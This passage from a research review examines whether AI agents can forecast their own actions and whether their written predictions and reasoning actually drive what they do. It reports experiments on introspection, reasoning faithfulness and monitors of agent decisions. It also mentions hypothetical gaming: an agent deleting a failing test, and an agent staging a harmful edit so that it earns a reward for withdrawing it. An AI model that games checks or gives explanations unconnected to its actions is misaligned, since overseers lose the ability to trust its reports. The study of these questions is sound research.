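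They also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own internal states as such. They accept that the models in *Looking Inward* may have had privileged access, but think those models could have got it by simulating their own answers. This distinction matters more for theories of self-awareness than for agents. If the shop's agent correctly predicts that it will delete a failing test, the owner can use the warning whether or not the agent simulated its own behaviour to get it.

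### Noticing a state and forecasting an action

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can notice their own internal states. He added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

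Singh and colleagues question what models are detecting when they make such reports. They added trials in which they left the model's internal activity unaltered but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the models could answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. These were open models, so the result may not hold for the Claude models Lindsey tested.

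Detecting an injected concept, even perfectly, is not forecasting, because the concept is already present in the model when it answers. When the shop's agent writes "If the test fails, I will stop and ask", the test hasn't failed, and the internal state that will lead the agent to stop or carry on doesn't exist yet. That state will depend on the error message, how many steps the agent has left, and what it has concluded by then. An agent could correctly report its present intention to stop and still do something else.

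### Why the studies disagree

The experiments on prediction differ in several ways that could account for their results.

| Study | What the model had to predict | Fine-tuned to predict itself | Compared with | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short answer | Yes | A rival trained on the same behaviour | 13 to 17 points in the main comparisons |
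| Naphade and colleagues | Words, choices, and the sources of its own text | No | Other models, without such training | Yes, on average |
| Song and colleagues | Which of two sentences or words is better | No | The probabilities of similar models | None found |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it does something across situations | No, in the main tests | The same question about AI in general, and other models' answers | None clear |

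The kind of behaviour being predicted probably matters most. The advantage is clearest when a model predicts something about a short answer it could give immediately. It disappears when the model predicts how often it will do something across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar's experiments found both results in the same fine-tuned models. The dilemma task is a possible exception, because the model had to predict a choice it would make after long reasoning. But there were only two options, and the model had already been given the whole problem.

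The choice of test items also affects the result. Naphade and colleagues kept only the 196 of 750 dilemmas on which three judge models disagreed strongly. A general idea of how AI models behave is less useful on such items, so self-knowledge can help more. But the other models' average behaviour explained nearly all of a model's exam accuracy, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing there.

When predicting its own behaviour, a model can beat an unrelated model more easily than a near-copy, but neither result shows that its advantage depends on being asked about itself. In a preliminary test, Blandfort and Pawar named a model and asked others to predict its exam accuracy from the exact questions. The predictors' answers fitted their own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). They seem to have drawn on their own ability when reading the questions, whichever model they were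 asked about. A model can therefore show an advantage in predicting itself without having any account of itself that it could report.

A contingency falls between these cases because it concerns a single situation, which the agent may already know well, but involves a long response to an observation it hasn't seen. To test one, the shop's owner could save the agent's state just before it edits `parse_date` and ask one copy what it would do if the sales report test failed. Twenty other copies would then receive the failing test result without seeing that answer. The owner would also ask another model to make the forecast from the same history, and ask the agent what AI agents in general would do. If 12 of the 20 copies stopped and asked, a good forecast would be "60% of the time", and "I will stop and ask" would be a poor one. The agent would show privileged access only if, over many such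 tests, its forecasts about itself were more accurate than both the other model's forecasts and its own forecasts about agents in general.

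## Whether the stated prediction drives the action

The contingency test described above hides the agent's statement from the copies that act. In ordinary use, an agent can read its own prediction, and the requirement to predict is partly meant to let that prediction influence the action. An agent that writes "this edit will break the sales report" is supposed to choose a different edit. Whether it does depends first on where the prediction appears in the text.

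### What the order of the text rules out

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. A prediction can therefore influence an action only if the model writes the prediction first. Even then, the model may have already chosen the action before writing the prediction.

PreAct's prompts put the prediction last, so it can influence only later actions. When Fu and colleagues deleted all old predictions, the model still wrote a list of possible results at every step, but no action could depend on it. The instruction to predict might still have helped, because it could lead the model to reason about possible results in its opening thought.

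ANTE puts the forecast before the tool call. Ge and colleagues write the probability of a whole step as a product:

P(step) = P(reasoning) × P(summary) × P(forecast) × P(trust or abstain) × P(tool call)

Each factor can depend on the history and the earlier parts of the step, so the tool call can depend on the forecast. But it doesn't have to, since the last factor could be the same whatever the forecast was.

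There are two reasons to expect the forecast to have little influence on the agent's next action. First, the forecast is about the check the agent is about to run, so the agent has probably already chosen that check in its reasoning. Second, the first stage of training may have weakened the forecast's influence. Ge and colleagues corrected forecasts in the example runs but left the tool calls unchanged, so in those steps the model learned to follow a forecast with a tool call that had originally followed a different forecast. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the influence later, but no published experiment seems to have changed an ANTE agent's forecast to see whether its next tool call changes.

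The stated prediction certainly drives the action when a program acts on it, as with gates, EvoBelief's learned rules and ANTE's method of selecting among candidate steps. When an agent writes a prediction and then chooses the action itself, the prediction may or may not drive that choice.

### Testing whether the text matters

Researchers have four main ways to test this.

| Test | What it can show | What can mislead |
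|---|---|---|
| Replace the text with a contrary version | The text is able to change the action | The agent may notice the false statement and correct it |
| Cut the text short and ask for the action | The missing part made a difference | The interruption itself may change the action |
| Put neutral filler in its place | How much the content matters, apart from length and format | The filler may confuse the model |
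| Read the coming action from the model's internal activity | Information about the action is present before the text states it | The model may not use that information, and later text may change the action |

Suppose the shop's agent has edited `parse_date` and written, "The sales report test will pass." It can now submit the repair or look at the report's code first. A researcher saves the agent's state and makes 60 copies. Twenty keep the original forecast, and 18 of them submit. In another 20, the researcher changes the forecast to "The sales report test will fail", and 5 submit. In the last 20, the researcher replaces the forecast with a neutral sentence about where the test file is, and 15 submit.

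Compared with the neutral sentence, the contrary forecast cut submissions from 15 to 5, while the agent's own forecast raised them only from 15 to 18. Most copies would have submitted without the agent's forecast. So a different forecast can change what an agent does even when the original forecast had little effect.

If 17 copies had submitted after reading that the test would fail, the forecast would seem not to have affected the decision to submit. But the agent might still have relied on its earlier reasoning, which could include "nothing else calls this function". The researcher would have to change that sentence too before concluding that the text had no influence.

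The choice of action also matters. An agent about to run the sales report test should run it whether it expects a pass or a failure, so an unchanged action would not be evidence about faithfulness. This is a problem for testing ANTE, because most of its scored forecasts about checks come just before the agent runs the check.

### Experiments that changed outcome predictions

A few of the experiments described earlier changed the predicted outcomes. PreAct lost its advantage on HotpotQA when Fu and colleagues replaced its predictions with random ones. When Chen and Chen swapped predictions between candidates, their scorer chose worse actions. Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions their agent's gate used, and the agent completed far less work.

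In all three studies, the content of the predictions seems to have affected what the agent did. But Chen and Chen gave the predictions to a separate scoring prompt, and Zhao and colleagues gave them to a gate that could block actions. In PreAct, the agent comes closer to using its own predictions, though only for later steps. Training on mismatched observations doesn't show whether a stated prediction drives the action either, because those agents didn't write predictions when they acted.

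The studies below mainly test reasoning in general rather than predictions specifically. An agent's reasoning may describe its situation, compare options and name an action, so it could influence the action more than a one-line forecast does. The forecast could have more influence if it contains the one fact that determines which action the agent chooses.

### A choice that settles halfway through the reasoning

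Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked an agent's choice of move while it reasoned. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid but not its earlier moves, and it reasoned before moving left, right, up or down.

The researchers cut the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision. At each point, they added a fixed ending that made the model choose immediately, and recorded the probability of each move. Over 1,276 decisions, the move the agent finally made had an average probability of 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92% in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average, and in the median decision it stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning.

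They also looked for a written commitment, meaning a concluding sentence that named the final move and was not followed by any mention of another move. Such a sentence appeared in 753 decisions. In all but one of these (99.87%), the preference had settled before the written commitment, with a median lead of 523 tokens. The order is unsurprising, because a model that has written "so I go left" and never mentions another move is unlikely to change its preference afterwards. The size of the lead matters more, because it means someone reading along would typically wait hundreds of tokens after the choice had settled before the agent announced it.

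In 63% of decisions, the reasoning had mentioned at least one move as a candidate before the preference settled, so the agent had often written something relevant before choosing. The settling point can be identified only in hindsight, because even when the final move had a probability above 90%, there was a 9% chance that the preference would change again.

#### How the text could still redirect the move

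In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues gave the model 396 mismatched pairs, each combining the grid from one decision with part of the model's reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When they made the model choose, the move originally paired with the reasoning had an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much reasoning they transplanted. The move originally paired with the grid had 13% to 17%. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

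The researchers added one sentence saying that, on a second look, the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time when its final move had a probability below 70%, and still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

These results are compatible with early settling. What the model wrote after the settling point did not change its choice, but different text there could have reversed it. The text before that point may have produced the choice. In the decisions with labelled sentences, 68% of sentences before the settling point described the grid, compared with 29% after it, so the earlier text may have supplied the information that the choice depended on. Similarly, the shop's agent might decide to edit `parse_date` after reading the code and then write three paragraphs supporting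 the edit. Those paragraphs would not change its decision, but a sentence about the eleven other parts of the program that call the function might.

This also suggests that the timing of a forecast matters. If an agent reasons at length and writes its forecast just before acting, as in ANTE, it may have chosen its action long before. The forecast could then change the action only if it contradicted that choice. This inference rests on one model in a grid world, and nobody seems to have tested it on forecasts.

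The transplant and the added sentence also have limits as tests. The model had to choose immediately, so it had no chance to notice and correct the false text. The added sentence named the correct move, which made it almost an instruction. A prediction such as "Moving left will hit a wall" might have had less effect.

Changing the model's internal activity worked much less well than changing the text. Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well how decisive the model was from its activity over the last 12 tokens. But when they altered this activity to favour a particular move, the model chose that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random change of the same size. Replacing the activity with that from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Other changes might work better, so the model may still use this information, but being able to read it from the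 activity doesn't show that it controls the action.

#### Walking into a wall

Part of the study comes closer to outcome predictions. The researchers asked the model about its surroundings, including what would happen after each move, such as whether it would hit a wall. They examined three decisions in which the agent had walked into a wall, and in all three the model correctly reported that the direction was blocked.

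The reports came from separate queries, so the agent may have moved without considering the question, rather than ignoring a prediction it had already made. The model could work out the relevant fact and still choose the wrong move, but the cases don't show whether it would have chosen differently if it had written the fact down just before moving, as a prediction requirement would make it do. The three cases were also chosen because they were failures, so they can't show how common the problem is.

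Okcu and colleagues checked more broadly whether changes in the preferred move coincided with corrected beliefs. They tracked six reports, on the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door, through 682 such changes. At least one report changed from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of them. All six reports stayed correct in 66 of the 161 cases where the preference changed from a best move to a worse one. But an agent can know which neighbouring cells are walls and still plan a bad route, so many of these changes could come from planning errors.

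A model's reports can still help a supervisor even if they don't cause its actions. The researchers built a monitor to predict when the agent was about to abandon a good move. Adding the agent's reports raised the monitor's area under the precision–recall curve from 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 for random warnings.

### Answers that survive a false first step

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had a GPT-4o agent answer questions, then reversed the logic of the first step in its reasoning and let it write the rest again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar the new answer was to the old one. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematics questions.

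In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that people are not causing global warming, but its final answer was almost identical to the original. Khanzadeh concludes that when an agent reasons about familiar facts, the stated reasoning often doesn't determine the answer, which comes from information already stored in the model. Mathematics is different because the agent usually needs the intermediate results to reach the answer.

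However, Khanzadeh also notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer. An agent that corrects a false statement is responding to its text. Suppose a researcher inserts "nothing else calls `parse_date`" into the shop agent's reasoning, and the agent searches the code and finds eleven calls. It would make the same repair as before, but that wouldn't mean its reasoning had no influence. The researcher would have to check whether later steps reject the false statement to tell whether the agent corrected it or ignored it.

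This difference probably explains part of the contrast with the grid world, where the model had to choose immediately after reading the false text and usually followed it. The figures are uncertain. The paper gives its sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 audits in others, and 30 audits are too few to produce all three percentages. The overall rate of unchanged answers, 77%, comes from the 30 audits.

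*Project Ariadne* tests reasoning in general, using questions rather than actions with consequences. If its pattern also held for outcome predictions, those predictions would influence the action most when the agent has to work out a result in order to choose, and least when it can already choose without doing so.

### Separating content from format

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a choice between acting and doing nothing. Qwen3-8B read a group conversation and decided whether to speak, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Speaking was right at about 13% of the decision points. When the model reasoned before answering, it spoke at 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 98.9% without reasoning. But it also missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%.

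Producing reasoning clearly changed what the model did. To test whether the content mattered, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which the model usually does when it doesn't reason. Much of the effect of cutting the text therefore came from disturbing the format, so the 27.7% figure doesn't by itself show that the second half of the reasoning often determined the choice.

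The difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, is an estimate of how much the content of the first half helped to keep the original decision. The effect is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. An experiment that simply deletes an agent's predictions could exaggerate their importance, because the agent may behave differently whenever part of its usual format is missing.

Mendi and Bent also trained simple classifiers to read the decision from the model's internal activity. Before the reasoning began, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.66, close to the 0.63 of a classifier given only the words of the conversation. They did no better three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.98 at the end. The decision therefore seems to form late, unlike the moves in the grid world. However, the methods differ, because Okcu and colleagues made their model choose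 at each point, while Mendi and Bent used simple classifiers, which can miss a decision that the model represents in a more complicated way. The score at the end is also hard to interpret, because the decision may already be written in the reasoning by then.

A version of the model trained to answer directly made better decisions overall. Classifiers could identify its choice before it wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.997, so any explanation it wrote afterwards would have come too late to influence that choice.

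#### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

Mendi and Bent then tried to train the model to depend more on its reasoning. A wrong decision earned nothing, and a correct one earned

1 + 0.3 × d

where d is 1 if completing the reasoning changed the decision from what it would have been after a cut partway through, and 0 otherwise. They trained three models with this reward and three with a reward for correct decisions only, and measured the difference between cutting and filler for each.

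| Model | Difference between filler and cutting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.6 |
| Rewarded for correct decisions | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Also rewarded for dependence | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

None of the models rewarded for dependence scored higher than the original model. Their average score was higher than that of the models rewarded only for correct decisions, but scores in the latter group varied too much for three runs to establish a difference.

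Mendi and Bent suggest that the reward failed because it had no filler control, so a model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever its content. The formula also favours putting off the right decision, which isn't the same as reasoning more faithfully. A model that has reached the right decision by the cut earns 1, while one that is wrong at the cut and then switches to the right one earns 1.3.

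Rewarding an agent for relying on its outcome predictions could cause the same problems. The agent might learn to propose a harmful edit, predict the harm, then withdraw the edit just to show that the prediction had an effect.

### Driving models whose words and actions disagree

With robot policies, researchers can compare what a model writes with the movement it produces. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies models that drive from camera images. Before giving a path, the paper's model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre and names it. It doesn't have to predict what will happen after the manoeuvre, so this study is also about reasoning in general.

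The researchers first compared two versions of an existing driving model, Alpamayo, on 200 scenes. Reinforcement learning often improved the model's path even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. A model trained only to improve its path can apparently do so without improving its explanations.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links, such as whether the description fits the image and whether the path fits the justification. They used its verdicts as part of the reward when training a driving model. The table compares this reward with others on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. A response counts as consistent only if all five links hold. Lower path error is better.

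| What the reward emphasised | Path error | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7 |
| An accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4 |
| Reasoning that agrees with an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5 |
| Reasoning from which one can predict the final answer | 5.55 | 25.0 |
| Reasoning that matters when other reasoning replaces it | 4.20 | 43.9 |
| Pinocchio's verdicts and an accurate path | 4.32 | 61.4 |

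Pinocchio gave the most consistent responses, but its path error was about 4% higher than with training for an accurate path. Some of the gain in consistency may reflect Gemini's preferences, because Gemini both labeled Pinocchio's training data and scored the results. The reward based on replacing the reasoning, which is the closest to Mendi and Bent's, barely improved consistency. It may still have made the action depend more on the reasoning, which these scores don't measure.

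Foutter and colleagues stress that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A model could choose its path directly from the image and write a matching justification that had no effect on the path. To prove that the text affects the path, one would have to change the named manoeuvre, for instance from "keep lane" to "turn right", and see whether the path turns right.

The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, the model trained only for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. The Pinocchio-trained model's reasoning and path were both suitable and properly connected in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. These percentages amount to only about five scenes and three, although the paper describes the difference as a 1.6-fold improvement.

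The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded suitably to the hazard in 21 scenes, while its reasoning did so in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path was suitable but the reasoning was not. Some of these may be coincidences, such as a car slowing down for another reason. In the rest, the image would have affected the driving without going through the text, so a supervisor who read only the text would not have known why the car slowed down.
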